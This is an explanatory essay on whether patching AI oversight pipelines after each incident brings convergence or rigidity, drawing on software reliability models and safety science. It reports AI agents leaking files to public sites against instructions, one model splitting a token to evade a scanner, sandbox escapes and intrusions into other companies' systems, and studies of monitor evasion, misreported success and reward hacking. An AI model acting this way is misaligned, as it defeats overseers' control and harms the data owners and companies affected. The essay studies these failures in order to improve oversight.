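# Does fixing AI oversight after each incident make it safer or more rigid?

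## What gets added after an AI incident, and how to tell progress from rigidity

Companies that develop advanced AI systems use controls such as tests before release, barriers between the system and the internet, and software that monitors what the system does. Together, the controls from training to public use form an oversight pipeline. They matter more now that companies run AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks, writing programs and moving files with little human attention to each step.

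An incident is an event in which an AI system, or the people and tools overseeing it, did something that the controls should have prevented. The developer usually responds with a patch, which is a rule, check, monitor, training change or design change added because of that incident. Railways, hospitals and airlines have worked this way for far longer than AI companies have, and safety researchers disagree about the long-term result. The process may converge, so that incidents per unit of use fall towards a low, stable level while the burden of controls stays bounded. Or it may ossify, so that controls accumulate without being removed and the pipeline grows costly and hard to change without becoming safer.

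### The pipeline from training to release

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a different mix of controls in each.

During research, the main control is containment, which limits the files, tools and networks that a model can reach. OpenAI trains its most capable models without an internet connection, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the company's published safety measures. A sandbox restricts the model's permissions, a virtual machine separates its work from the host computer, and a network boundary cuts the whole cluster off from outside networks.

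Monitors check what the model does, and often the reasoning it writes down, for signs of trouble. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automated layers, from probes of the model's internal activity to automated investigations, followed by a human response. If those people decide to intervene, they need a way to stop the model. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of that decision. The system also stops the output if Control Room itself fails.

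Before a model gets more freedom, testers put it in prepared situations and record its behaviour. Safety reviewers then assess the model and its safeguards together. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI says it would eventually like to have a safety case at such points. A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. OpenAI concedes that it will be hard to make this argument as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

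Once employees start using the model for real work, it can reach the internet, staff messages and the company's source code. The system now relies more on human approval, holding back a sensitive action until a person allows it. Filters block dangerous requests, such as those for help with a cyberattack. After public release, OpenAI's staff and AI agents also search for users who are misusing the model.

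Incident reporting is part of all of this, bringing failures to people who can investigate and disclose them. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* set up a channel in September 2026 through which any employee can flag a case. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that a case ready for disclosure must be published within six business days, and one that needs a minor investigation within twelve. Other developers' plans are similar in outline. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, lists testing during training and both before and after deployment, conditions for halting development, and periodic updates to the policy itself.

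### One incident and five patches

Suppose a company tells an agent to turn a file of customer records into charts and to keep every file on the local machine. The charting program rejects the file as too large. The agent uploads it to a public file-sharing site, passes the link to an online charting service, and reports the job as finished. An employee finds the link two days later.

The company is invented, but real agents have done similar things. Fried and Sabin describe agents that put a workbook on public hosting services despite instructions to use only local files. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that was told to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service. It submitted them publicly on the code-sharing site GitHub because it was following the instructions for its benchmark.

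The company's next move would normally be a root cause analysis, a structured investigation that ends in recommended fixes. With agents this can cost a good deal before anyone has fixed anything. Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, report that METR's investigators had about 1,300 agent transcripts to get through after one breach in 2026, and spent roughly $400,000 on AI tools to analyse the evidence. For the uploaded customer file, an investigator might recommend any of these:

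| Patch | What it costs | What it stops |
|---|---|---|
| A written rule: never upload files to public sites | Minutes to write, then one more line for every agent to follow | Uploads that the agent recognises as covered, when it obeys |
| A monitor that looks for uploads | Computing power on every job, and reviewers' time | Uploads it recognises, if something halts them before the file leaves |
| Human approval before any upload | A person's attention each time, for harmless uploads too | Uploads that reach the person and that the person refuses |
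| Further training of the model | A training run and a new round of tests | Anything from this one situation to all unauthorised sharing, depending on how far the lesson carries |
| Removal of the network connection | Every task that needs the internet | Uploads to any outside site, for as long as the barrier holds |

A written rule is the easiest fix to add but probably the weakest in this case, because the agent already had an instruction and broke it. OpenAI found that its models became worse at retaining instructions over long jobs, so a second instruction could fail the same way as the first.

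Monitors and approval steps depend on recognising the dangerous action. In another case from OpenAI, a scanner blocked a model from using an authentication token, a kind of digital key. The model split the token into two disguised fragments and rejoined them while the program ran, so the scanner didn't detect it. An agent could get a customer file past an approval step in much the same way. OpenAI responded with a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can pause the session. This covers more than checking each action separately, but it also means more material to review.

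Removing the connection eliminates the hazard, which is safety engineers' term for a state of the system that can lead to a loss. The hazard here is an agent that holds private records and has an open route to the public internet. The other four patches leave that state in place and try to make the agent less likely to exploit it. Closing the route also prevents the agent from fetching software or looking anything up, and it works only if the route is fully closed. The model in the GitHub case got out through a vulnerability in its sandbox, which it found in about an hour.

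How much a patch prevents depends on more than its type. If the company blocks only the address of that one file-sharing site, it has made a design change that stops little beyond a repeat of the same incident. A training change aimed at forgotten instructions could prevent many kinds of incident that have nothing to do with uploads. Developers also seldom choose just one patch. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published after a serious breach in July 2026, announced work on containment, monitoring and alignment (training models to behave as their developers intend) together. Combining these changes is sensible protection, but a later fall in incidents would not show which one had caused it.

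### Measuring convergence

The basic measure of convergence is the number of incidents per unit of use. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) reports that severe evasion of monitoring and severe misrepresentation of success each occurred in about 2% of 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. Repeating that survey every few months with the same definitions would show whether these rates were falling.

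The unit used to measure incident rates matters because sessions vary in length. One session may last five minutes and another a week, and the longer one gives an agent many more chances to go wrong. A company that moves its agents to longer jobs could see incidents per session rise while incidents per hour of work fall.

Repeat incidents of the same type are a more direct test of the patches than the overall incident rate. If customer files keep turning up on public sites after the company has patched against uploads, the patch has failed, even if the overall rate has fallen. The result depends on how broadly the company defines a type. "Uploads to a particular site" may never recur while "private data leaving the company" continues by other routes, so the company should set its categories before it sees the results.

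The last measure is the time to detect an incident and stop it. 日本時事新聞 describes a September 2026 case in which OpenAI's monitors flagged an agent within 15 minutes of its reaching an outside chatbot. A person began checking three minutes later, but the job ran on for about two and a half hours. A 35-second halt shortens only the last step, after someone has decided to stop the job. Companies need to time detection, human judgement and the halt separately, or they may speed up a step that was already fast.

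### Measuring ossification

The simplest way to measure growing rigidity is to compare the number of controls added with the number removed. A pipeline that gained forty controls in a year and lost one is not necessarily worse, because all forty may be useful. But the imbalance raises the suspicion that some are safety clutter, the research term for procedures, documents and activities that are done in the name of safety but do not make the work safer.

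The false-alarm load is the number of harmless events that controls send to reviewers in a given time. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* summarises a study in which AI models caught about 98% of reward hacking, where an agent games the measure of success instead of doing the task. The models also raised 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches.

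A ratio like that depends on how common the misbehaviour is. Suppose a monitor catches 98% of bad sessions and wrongly flags 5% of good ones. If 2% of 10,000 sessions are bad, reviewers receive 196 real alerts and 490 false ones. If the company's patches then reduce bad sessions to 0.2%, reviewers receive about 20 real alerts and 499 false ones. The monitor is as accurate as before, but the share of alerts that are real has dropped from 29% to under 4%. Successful prevention has made the reviewers' job duller and more tempting to skip.

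This is why the share of alerts or approval requests that people clear without checking belongs on the list. A high approval rate is weak evidence of the problem, since most requests are harmless and a careful reviewer would approve them too. Approvals granted within a second or two are stronger evidence, as are approvals of planted test requests that should have been refused.

The remaining measure is the share of legitimate jobs that the controls stop or delay. OpenAI called the first version of its safeguards for long-running models deliberately conservative, and said it had kept tuning them to reduce unnecessary interruptions. It didn't say how many of these there had been, so the improvement is hard to judge.

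### Why incident counts mislead

The number of incidents a company records is a product of three things:

recorded incidents = amount of use × incidents per unit of use × share detected

Only the middle term measures safety. The other two rise when the product is popular and when the monitors improve. Suppose the company with the charting agent patches its pipeline for a year, with these (invented) results:

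| | Before | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Agent sessions per year | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Incidents per 10,000 sessions | 20 | 6 |
| Incidents that happened | 200 | 600 |
| Share detected | 30% | 80% |
| Incidents recorded | 60 | 480 |
| Controls in force | 25 | 64 |
| False alarms per year | 1,000 | 40,000 |
| Approvals granted within two seconds | 20% | 85% |
| Harmless jobs blocked | 1% | 4% |

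Recorded incidents have gone up eightfold, although any given session is 70% less likely to go wrong. Even after adjusting for increased use, the recorded rate falls only from 6 to 4.8 per 10,000 sessions, because better detection hides most of the improvement. Conversely, if the monitors had got worse or employees had stopped reporting, the count might have fallen while the agents became more dangerous.

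A real company cannot observe how many incidents it missed, so it has to estimate the share it detected, for example by staging incidents or rereading a sample of sessions that raised no alarm. OpenAI lists such methods, including simulated attacks on its monitoring and audits of current internal traffic.

Counting incidents by publication date adds another distortion. The six incidents that Fried and Sabin reported all became public on one day in September 2026, though the earliest dated from October 2025. A chart based on publication dates would show a sudden spike, even though the incidents did not happen all at once.

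The models change as well. OpenAI noted that earlier models stopped when they met a barrier and returned to the user, while the new one often kept looking for a way round it. A more persistent model can cause more incidents under the same controls, so a flat incident rate might hide real progress in the controls. One remedy is to rerun past situations with the new safeguards in place. OpenAI did this with a small set of cases and caught considerably more of the misbehaviour. But replays mostly test for repeats and reveal little about new kinds of failure. For those, OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) adds adversarial auditing, in which testers deliberately look for problems.

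### Converging and ossifying at once

The lower half of the table describes the same company in the same year. Its agents cause fewer incidents per session, but its reviewers have more work than they can handle and people approve requests by reflex. Under a strict definition, a pipeline can't be both converging and ossifying, because convergence requires the burden to stay bounded. But one part of a pipeline may converge while another ossifies. Containment may be getting better at stopping the uploads it was built to stop while the approval step ossifies, and an average over the whole pipeline would hide both trends.

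That combination could make the pipeline brittle, so that it handles foreseen disturbances well but fails abruptly on unforeseen ones. The company's good record comes from incidents of known types, and it would need its tired reviewers to handle a new type. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, raised this sort of risk in his response to OpenAI's account of its long-running model, writing that a developer who patches "the marginal issue over and over" is sitting on a time bomb.

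Safety science has rival views of what to do about this. The safety scientist Erik Hollnagel uses "Safety-I" to mean managing safety by finding what went wrong and preventing it, which is the logic behind most patches. His alternative, Safety-II, studies and supports the everyday adjustments that make work go right. It grew out of resilience engineering, a field concerned with how systems adapt to surprises. The engineer Nancy Leveson uses "Safety-III" to mean designing the whole system to eliminate or control hazards. For the charting agent, that would mean asking why it ever held customer records and an open connection at the same time.

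## The case that repeated fixes make oversight safer

The argument for patching after every incident is that nobody can list every fault in advance, but each incident exposes one, and a good patch removes it. A fault is a weakness in a model, control or procedure that causes an incident under the right circumstances, such as a sandbox that leaves one route to the internet unguarded. The faults that cause the most trouble also tend to come up first, so the earliest patches do the most good. A company that keeps patching should end up with only faults that cause incidents too rarely to matter much.

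### Learning from incidents at OpenAI

In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* (21 October 2026), OpenAI urges governments to regulate advanced AI by "establishing consensus safeguards today, learning from experience, and strengthening rules as capabilities evolve". It says policy should be revised repeatedly because of the pace of AI development, and that the pursuit of perfect policy shouldn't get in the way of good policy.

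OpenAI's main example began as a test of how well its models could hack, with their safeguards reduced to show the full extent of the risk. The models bypassed the controls that isolated them, then compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. OpenAI wants to use what it learned to strengthen alignment, monitoring, security and incident response.

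In *The Defender's Window*, OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman wrote that the same incident "showed that we underestimated the real-world cyber capabilities" of the company's models, and that OpenAI was strengthening its safety requirements in response. If an incident corrects a mistaken belief about what models can do, the company can revise every control that relied on that belief, not just the one that failed.

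OpenAI applies similar reasoning to its own releases. In its account of the long-running model that kept looking for ways round barriers, OpenAI argues that test conditions never perfectly match real use. The company therefore gave a limited group access and monitored what happened. When problems appeared, it paused access, wrote new tests for the problems its earlier tests had missed, and strengthened the model and its safeguards. It then restored access under continued monitoring.

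A company that sells these models has an interest in releasing them now and tightening the rules later. The argument may still be right, but that interest is a reason to look at an industry with a longer record.

### Aviation's accident record

Air accident investigators establish what caused a crash and recommend changes meant to prevent a repeat. Willie Walsh, director general of the airlines' trade association IATA, says, "Accident investigation helps us improve safety."

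IATA (2026) counted 51 accidents in 38.7 million flights in 2025, or 1.32 per million. The fatal accident rate fell by more than a third in about a decade, from one per 3.5 million flights between 2012 and 2016 to one per 5.6 million between 2021 and 2025.

The accident rate looks flatter in the latest years. The 2025 rate was lower than the 1.42 of 2024 but slightly higher than the five-year average of 1.27, and there were eight fatal accidents against an average of six. With numbers this small, a difference of two could easily be chance. A low rate that fluctuates from year to year is also roughly what convergence would look like once an industry has fixed its most common faults. The real improvement may even be larger than the published one, because IATA's definition of an accident includes damage above $1 million. That threshold hasn't been adjusted for inflation since 2005, so milder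 accidents now count.

Walsh gives rigid obstacles near runways as an example of a fault that an accident can expose. In several recent accidents, these obstacles made the outcome worse and probably turned survivable crashes into fatal ones. Once investigators have established this at one airport, other airports can remove similar obstacles before an aircraft hits them.

It is harder to show that investigations caused the long fall in accidents. If they did, one might expect the regions that complete more of their investigation reports to have fewer accidents. IATA's figures allow a rough comparison:

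| Region | Accident reports completed, 2019–2023 | Accidents per million flights, 2021–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Commonwealth of Independent States | 81% | 2.26 |
| North America | 78% | 1.33 |
| Europe | 75% | 1.11 |
| Asia-Pacific | 68% | 0.99 |
| North Asia | 67% | 0.18 |
| Middle East and North Africa | 67% | 1.01 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 60% | 2.02 |
| Africa | 19% | 9.37 |

Africa fits the expectation, with by far the fewest completed reports and the most accidents, but the other regions don't. The Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, completes the largest share of its reports but has the second-highest accident rate. North Asia completes two-thirds of its reports and has the lowest rate.

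This is weak evidence against the value of investigations. The two columns cover different years, an airline from one region can crash in another, and the figure for the Commonwealth of Independent States is based on about three accidents a year. Regions also share the benefits of investigations, because a report from one country can change how airlines everywhere fly or maintain the same aircraft. Still, the comparison means that aviation's record is consistent with the argument but doesn't prove it. Newer aircraft and better training could also have lowered the accident rate, and studies of how organisations perform after their own accidents test the argument more directly.

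### The arithmetic of removing faults

Software engineers have expressed the argument mathematically in reliability growth models. One of the simplest is the Jelinski–Moranda model. In *Parameter Estimation for a Specific Software Reliability Model*, Spreij (1985) examined how to estimate its unknown quantities from failure data.

The model starts with a system that contains N faults, each of which causes incidents at the same rate, f. The total incident rate is

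incident rate = f × N

Suppose an oversight system has N faults, and each adds f to the rate of incidents. After an incident, an engineer finds the fault responsible and removes it without disturbing anything else. The rate drops from f × N to f × (N − 1), and each further perfect fix lowers it by another f.

Suppose an oversight pipeline has 20 faults, each of which causes an incident once every 20 weeks on average. The company running it begins with one incident a week. After ten fixes it has one every two weeks, and after nineteen it has one every 20 weeks. The company can remove each fault only after that fault causes an incident, so the first ten fixes take about 13 weeks on average and all twenty take about 72, including 20 for the last fault.

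Engineers can also use the lengthening gaps between incidents to estimate how many faults remain. If the gaps grow quickly, there are probably few. Littlewood (2005), in *Dependability Assessment of Software-based Systems*, warns that engineers can't trust a model that makes such estimates to be accurate until they have checked it against the system in question. But they have ways of checking, and Littlewood says they can generally get trustworthy predictions when the reliability they need is modest.

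### Why the worst faults go first

The Jelinski–Moranda model treats all faults as equally troublesome. Real faults differ enormously, and this helps the case for fixing them as they appear.

Suppose a system has five faults that each cause an incident every 10 weeks, and 1,000 that each cause one every 10,000 weeks. The five common faults together produce 0.5 incidents a week, and the thousand rare ones produce 0.1. Each common fault will almost certainly cause an incident within a year or so. Fixing those five removes 83% of the incidents, even though they make up less than 1% of the faults.

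The best-known evidence for this pattern comes from Edward Adams's 1984 study of the fault histories of IBM's large computer systems. According to Littlewood, more than 60% of the faults were "5000-year" bugs, meaning that each caused a failure about once in 5,000 years of combined use by many customers around the world. The systems contained many thousands of these faults and still worked acceptably. Fenton and Neil (1999), in *Software metrics*, report that Adams also found that a small proportion of the hidden faults caused most of the failures.

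Data like these are unusual. Jones (2020), in *What do we know about software reliability?*, points out that most collections of software faults don't record how much people used the software. IBM charged customers by machine usage, so Adams could calculate how often each fault appeared per unit of use. AI companies would need similar usage records to distinguish a rare fault from one that few people have had the chance to encounter.

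Adams concluded that most of the benefit of fixing faults came from removing a fairly small number of frequent ones that turned up early in a program's life. After that, a typical customer would do better to ignore most newly discovered faults unless they caused trouble. Every fix cost money to prepare and install, and some introduced new errors, so fixing the rarest faults could easily be worse than leaving them alone.

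That advice needs two qualifications for AI. A developer with thousands of customers will meet a rare fault far more often than any one customer does. If 5,000 machines run for a year, a fault that occurs once in 5,000 years of use will appear about once. Rare faults can also be severe. An agent that breaks into another company's network might be a concern even at that rate, while one that misnames a file would not be. So an AI company would have to sort its faults by potential harm as well as frequency.

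Even so, a system with many faults can become much more reliable. Littlewood reports that the 1995 and 1998 versions of Microsoft Windows ran for about 300 hours between failures, and later versions for about 3,000, although the later versions were larger and had more faults. He estimates that Windows XP had over a million faults.

Fenton and Neil report a related result from two releases of a large commercial system. Almost all the faults that testers found before release were in parts of the program that then had almost no failures in use. One explanation is that testers examined those parts thoroughly and engineers fixed the faults they found. The researchers couldn't confirm this because they had no data on how much testing each part received. If it is right, a long list of past problems may be a sign of careful inspection rather than poor quality. The same could be true of an AI company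 that reports many incidents.

### How quickly the gains shrink

Brady, Anderson and Ball, in *Murphy’s law, the fitness of evolving species*, worked out how fast a large system should improve when its faults differ this much. Take one fault that has a small probability E of causing a failure in any given test. Its chance of surviving t tests is about e^(−Et), which shrinks quickly. But a large system contains faults with many different values of E, and its overall failure rate falls more slowly:

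failure rate ≈ k / t

Here k is a constant that depends on the system and the range of tests. After t tests, engineers have removed most of the faults that appear much more often than once in t tests. Faults that appear much less often cause few failures for now, so most of the remaining failures come from faults that appear about once in t tests.

Under this formula, doubling the amount of testing halves the failure rate, but each doubling takes twice as long as the one before. If the first takes a week, the tenth takes nearly ten years. Brady and colleagues found that this is about the best anyone can expect under fairly general assumptions. To get software that runs for 10,000 hours between failures, engineers must test it for at least 10,000 hours.

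Proving that a system is reliable takes longer still. Littlewood says that supporting a claim of x hours between failures typically takes tens or hundreds of times x hours of testing. A system that has run for x hours without failure has only about an even chance of running for another x without one. For the flight control software in airliners, the target is a failure probability of one in a billion per hour, and a billion hours is more than 110,000 years. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, found that reliability growth models do not avoid the need for such impractical amounts of testing.

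Repeated fixes are therefore much better at reducing common incidents than at ruling out rare disasters. An AI company can watch its rate of misplaced files fall over a few months, but a few months without a catastrophe don't show that an agent will never cause one. The company also wouldn't want to wait for a catastrophe to discover the fault behind it.

### When the system keeps changing

This section has so far covered only the removal of faults. Real systems also gain faults, because people keep altering them. Belady and Lehman's *A model of large program development* includes a "law of continuing change", under which a program in use keeps changing until its owners decide it would be cheaper to freeze it and build a new one.

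A small extension of the Jelinski–Moranda model takes account of this. It is an illustration, and nobody should read its numbers as estimates for a real company. Suppose engineers attempt one fix after every incident. The fix removes the fault with probability p, and it adds a new fault with probability r. Meanwhile, other changes to the system add a faults a week. If the system has n faults at some moment, incidents occur at a rate of f × n, and on average

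weekly change in n = a − (p − r) × f × n

When there are many faults, there are also many incidents and many fixes, so n falls. When there are few, changes to the system add faults faster than the fixes remove them, so n rises. The two effects balance when the incident rate reaches

f × n = a / (p − r)

Suppose 80% of fixes work and 20% add a new fault, so that p is 0.8 and r is 0.2. On average, each fix removes a net 0.6 faults. If changes add 0.1 faults a week, incidents settle at 0.1 / 0.6, or about 0.17 a week, which is one every six weeks. If changes add 0.5 faults a week, incidents settle at about 0.83 a week, five times as many, even though the engineers are just as skilled.

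Other values show how much the quality of the fixes matters:

| Faults added by changes each week (a) | Chance that a fix works (p) | Chance that a fix adds a fault (r) | Incidents per week in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.17 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.83 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 2.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Keeps rising |

Perfect fixes can only reduce the incident rate to a, the rate at which changes to the system add new faults, because each new fault causes one incident before anyone removes it. To lower the rate further, the company has to change the system more slowly, find faults before they cause incidents, or make each fix broad enough to remove several faults at once. If fixes add as many faults as they remove, the incident rate never stabilizes.

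The formula doesn't include the number of faults at the start. A badly built pipeline takes longer to settle than a good one, but both end up at the same rate if they have the same values of a, p and r.

The value of f doesn't appear either, which gives the optimistic view some unexpected support. If people start using an AI system ten times as much, every fault causes incidents ten times as often, and incidents jump at first. But the company also finds faults ten times faster, so the weekly number of incidents eventually returns to where it was, which is a tenth as many per session. A more persistent model, which probes every weakness harder, would have a similar effect. So a burst of incidents after a release is compatible with convergence if it fades. This assumes that the company fixes each fault promptly, since a fault left in place for a month can cause many incidents.

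### Whether AI oversight meets the conditions

The formula gives a low incident rate when the system changes slowly, most fixes work, and few have side effects. Old, stable software can meet these conditions quite well. Brady and colleagues, citing Adams, mention a version of their model in which each fix removes a net 0.85 faults. With that figure instead of 0.6, a system that gains half a fault a week would settle at about 0.59 incidents a week.

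The pace of change is the hardest condition for AI companies to meet. They keep replacing their models and giving agents new tools and longer tasks, and a new model can bring many new faults at once. New uses can also expose faults even if nobody changes the system. Brady and colleagues show that testing removes only the minimum number of faults needed to pass the tests, leaving as many as could have survived them. When a different tester takes over the software, they often find important faults quite quickly. Similarly, an agent that has worked safely on charts for a year might reveal important faults on its first day working on payroll.

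It may also be harder to tell whether an AI fix has worked. As Littlewood explains, software that fails in certain circumstances will always fail in those circumstances, so an engineer can recreate them and see whether the problem has gone. An AI model can respond differently to the same request, so one good response proves little. Companies can partly make up for this by running each test many times. They can also keep the tests and repeat them after every change. Brady and colleagues note that many software developers do this, and that it lets them quickly remove new faults in parts they have already tested.

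The comparison with software also leaves out the work that controls create. A corrected line of code adds no ongoing work, but a new monitor or approval step does, and that work could raise the incident rate. If reviewers become so busy that the chance of a fix working falls from 0.8 to 0.4, with r still at 0.2 and a at 0.5, the settled rate triples from 0.83 incidents a week to 2.5.

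## The case that repeated fixes make oversight rigid

When a company patches its oversight pipeline, the fault may disappear, but the patch remains, along with any work it creates. Some safety researchers think this is how careful organisations end up with more rules than anyone can follow, and that new rules can take away the flexibility that kept most of the work safe. The best-known version of this view is Erik Hollnagel's Safety-II.

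### Work as imagined and work as done

*From Safety-I to Safety-II* (Hollnagel, Wears and Braithwaite, 2015) applies the argument to hospitals. If a task goes wrong once in 10,000 attempts, investigators study only that failure and not the 9,999 successes. They look for the cause, then remove it or put a barrier in its way. Hollnagel and colleagues call this "find and fix". It makes sense for a machine, which an engineer can take apart to see which component failed, but they think it makes much less sense for a hospital ward.

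The argument starts with the gap between "work as imagined", the work a procedure describes, and "work as done", what people actually do. Procedures are written for normal conditions, but real patients have several illnesses at once, equipment goes missing and colleagues are busy elsewhere. Nobody can write instructions for every combination, and the hospital will probably have changed before anyone finishes describing it.

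Staff close the gap by making up for missing time, materials or information and by avoiding conditions they know to be harmful. These adjustments are approximate but nearly always good enough.

Suppose a nurse skips a second check of a label to reach a very sick patient sooner. The nurse has probably done this many times with good results. This time a pharmacist has also taken a shortcut, one that was just as common and had also helped patients before, and the patient gets the wrong drug. Hollnagel and colleagues conclude that success and failure both come from everyday variation in how people work. A rule that suppresses the variation behind a failure will therefore also suppress some of what makes the work succeed.

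One example is a clinical guideline on headaches or asthma that runs to fifty pages or more. An emergency doctor who read and applied all of it for every such patient would have almost no time to treat anyone.

Under Safety-II, investigators first study how a task usually goes right, then ask why it went wrong this time. They also prioritise frequent events over severe ones, because frequent events are easier to understand and change. This would help an organisation whose safety record is improving, because it has fewer incidents to learn from each year but still has plenty of ordinary work to study. An AI company could do the same by reading a sample of agent sessions that went well.

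Hollnagel and colleagues accept that most harmful events are simple enough for find and fix, and they want to combine that approach with Safety-II. They also say that well-engineered, predictable systems such as aviation need few adjustments. So although the fall in airline accidents supports the case for patching, it doesn't count against Safety-II.

How this applies to AI depends on whether an oversight pipeline is more like an airliner or an emergency department, and parts of it resemble each. A network boundary is more like an airliner, because it has a precise job and engineers can test whether it works. The instructions for an agent that works for days on unfamiliar tasks are much more like a hospital procedure.

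Leveson (2020), in *Safety III*, disputes Hollnagel's picture of conventional practice and sees little or no resemblance between Safety-I and real safety engineering. The history of accidents also contains many successful rules. *Compliance and Initiative in the Production of Safety*, by Le Coze and Journé, includes the case of a train that crashed and caught fire at Meudon, France, in 1842, killing 55 passengers. Many couldn't get out because a railway employee had locked the carriage doors after departure, as was then the practice. Railways stopped locking the doors after the accident. Fixes usually add constraints, but this one removed a constraint and gave passengers more room to act.

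### How rules pile up

Safety-II explains how a single rule can do harm, but organisations have many rules, and research on safety clutter explains why. *Safety clutter*, by Raheemy, Hallowell and colleagues, traces the idea to a 2018 study in which the safety researchers Rae, Provan, Weber and Dekker identified three mechanisms behind it.

Duplication means adding an activity that does the same job as an existing one. Lim, Lingard and colleagues (2025), in *Decluttering Safety*, interviewed 18 people from across the Australian construction industry. An employers' representative told them about written plans for hazardous work that had grown to between 60 and 90 pages. Companies knew that nobody read the plans, so they gave workers a short risk-assessment card to fill in, but they kept the plans too.

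Generalisation means applying a rule outside the setting it was meant for. In *Safety clutter and what to do about it*, a talk for Australian employers and safety staff, Provan (2020) described companies that required permits for dangerous jobs, then for every job. Workers had to complete five or ten times as many permits. They became very quick at it and stopped giving extra thought to the one in five jobs that were really dangerous.

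Over-specification means adding detail until a simple practice becomes a burden. A company might begin by asking staff to check that a file contains no customer data before an agent uploads it. After a few incidents, that request could become a form with thirty fields.

The 2018 study also found two asymmetries that make these mechanisms hard to reverse. Safety tasks are easier to add than to remove, and incidents regularly prompt people to add them, while very little prompts people to remove any. Provan describes a company whose drivers had to record their route and rest stops on a form for a manager to sign. The company later installed a system that tracked every vehicle at all hours, but drivers kept filling in the form. When Provan asked why, the staff repeated the form's original purpose, then admitted that they probably didn't need it any more.

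Fear of blame helps explain why people keep useless safety tasks. According to Provan, people who question a safety task worry about seeming not to care about safety, or about going to jail if an accident follows. Someone who keeps a useless task faces neither risk, and other people usually do the extra work. An AI company's managers would be in much the same position if they wanted to drop a monitor they had announced publicly after an incident.

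### What construction workers regard as clutter

In June 2026, Raheemy and colleagues published the most detailed study of clutter so far. Serious injuries and deaths in North American construction had stopped falling despite decades of investment in safety, and the researchers wanted to establish what people in the industry mean by clutter and what kinds exist. They held three full-day focus groups with 29 safety professionals, who had 544 years of construction experience between them. One researcher also spent about 200 hours on 11 building sites, following crews through whole shifts and asking 26 people about their tasks as they worked.

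The researchers define clutter as waste within a safety activity. A briefing before a job might be useful in itself, for example, but wasteful if the same crew hears it three times in one day. They sorted the waste into 11 types, which belong to four families:

| Family | Types | Example from construction | Possible equivalent in AI oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excessive | Overcomplicated, overdone, repetitive | A permit needs signatures from four departments, only one of which has relevant oversight | Three monitors flag the same upload, and a person has to clear each alert |
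| Irrelevant | Misguided, misplaced, dead-end | A dozen near-miss reports arrive each week, too many for the recipient to read | Agents write a safety note after every job, and nobody opens the notes |
| Inaccessible | Unreachable, noisy, buried | Dozens of minor tick-boxes on a form distract workers from serious risks | A real warning sits among thousands of routine log entries |
| Invalid | Incorrect, obsolete | New workers get training for a task that is no longer part of the job | A check looks for a bad habit of a model that the company has retired |

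A company can fix the first three families of clutter by changing how it does the activity. The researchers call the fourth "pure clutter" because better timing or a shorter form wouldn't make it useful.

Some of the clutter took a lot of time. One crew began its meetings at 6:25 and started work at 9:25. One worker spent more than an hour and a half each morning on four overlapping forms. Several people attributed the growth of clutter directly to accidents. A field leader said that after an accident, managers add something new without asking why the existing procedures failed, and "do not stop to think there are already loads of procedure".

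The study shows that experienced people in many parts of the industry recognise the problem. It doesn't show how common each type of clutter is, because the researchers chose the sites for variety. They also didn't test whether clutter causes injuries, although the headline of *Construction safety clutter reduces effectiveness of safety systems, research finds*, a news report from the Australian professional body AIHS, suggests they did.

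Workers' opinions are also an imperfect guide to which tasks are waste. A check that prevents one death in ten years will seem pointless almost every time someone performs it. To find out whether a check is useful, someone has to look at what it produces.

Provan checked whether hazard cards were working at a mine where workers filled one in before each job. Managers believed the cards worked because people completed them. Provan and the staff went through a month's worth, about 8,000 cards, and found two that named a hazard. The same worker had written both, on consecutive days, about the same broken machine. On the third day the machine was still broken, but the job was urgent, so the worker did it anyway and ticked the boxes. Hazards might have been very rare, but the one that the cards did identify was still there when the worker went ahead. Provan runs a safety consultancy and told this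 story from memory, so it is weaker evidence than a published audit. Still, an AI company could easily run the same check by counting how many of a month's approvals changed what an agent did.

### Firebreaks in the wrong place

Even a pipeline without clutter can become brittle. In 1999, the physicist Jean Carlson and the control engineer John Doyle described one way this happens and named it "highly optimized tolerance". They studied systems that design or evolution has tuned to withstand particular disturbances.

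One of their models is a forest whose owner wants as many trees as possible. Sparks start fires, and each fire burns every tree it can reach. Firebreaks, which are strips without trees, stop a fire from spreading but take up land. If the owner knows where sparks usually fall, the best design puts most of the firebreaks there. The forest can then hold many trees and lose few in a typical fire, but it is extremely vulnerable to sparks in unexpected places.

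A simplified version shows how large the effect can be. Suppose the forest is a strip of 1,000 plots and the owner can afford ten firebreaks. A road runs beside the first 100 plots, and nearly all sparks come from passing traffic. The owner can put a firebreak after every tenth plot along the road, or space the ten firebreaks evenly through the whole forest:

| Design | Plots that burn after a spark near the road | Plots that burn after a spark elsewhere |
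|---|---|---|
| Firebreaks near the road | 10 | 900 |
| Firebreaks evenly spaced | 91 | 91 |

If 1% of sparks fall away from the road, the first design loses about 19 plots per fire on average and the second loses 91. The owner is right to choose the first, and will probably see years of small fires that seem to confirm the choice. The first design loses more on average only when more than about 9% of sparks fall away from the road.

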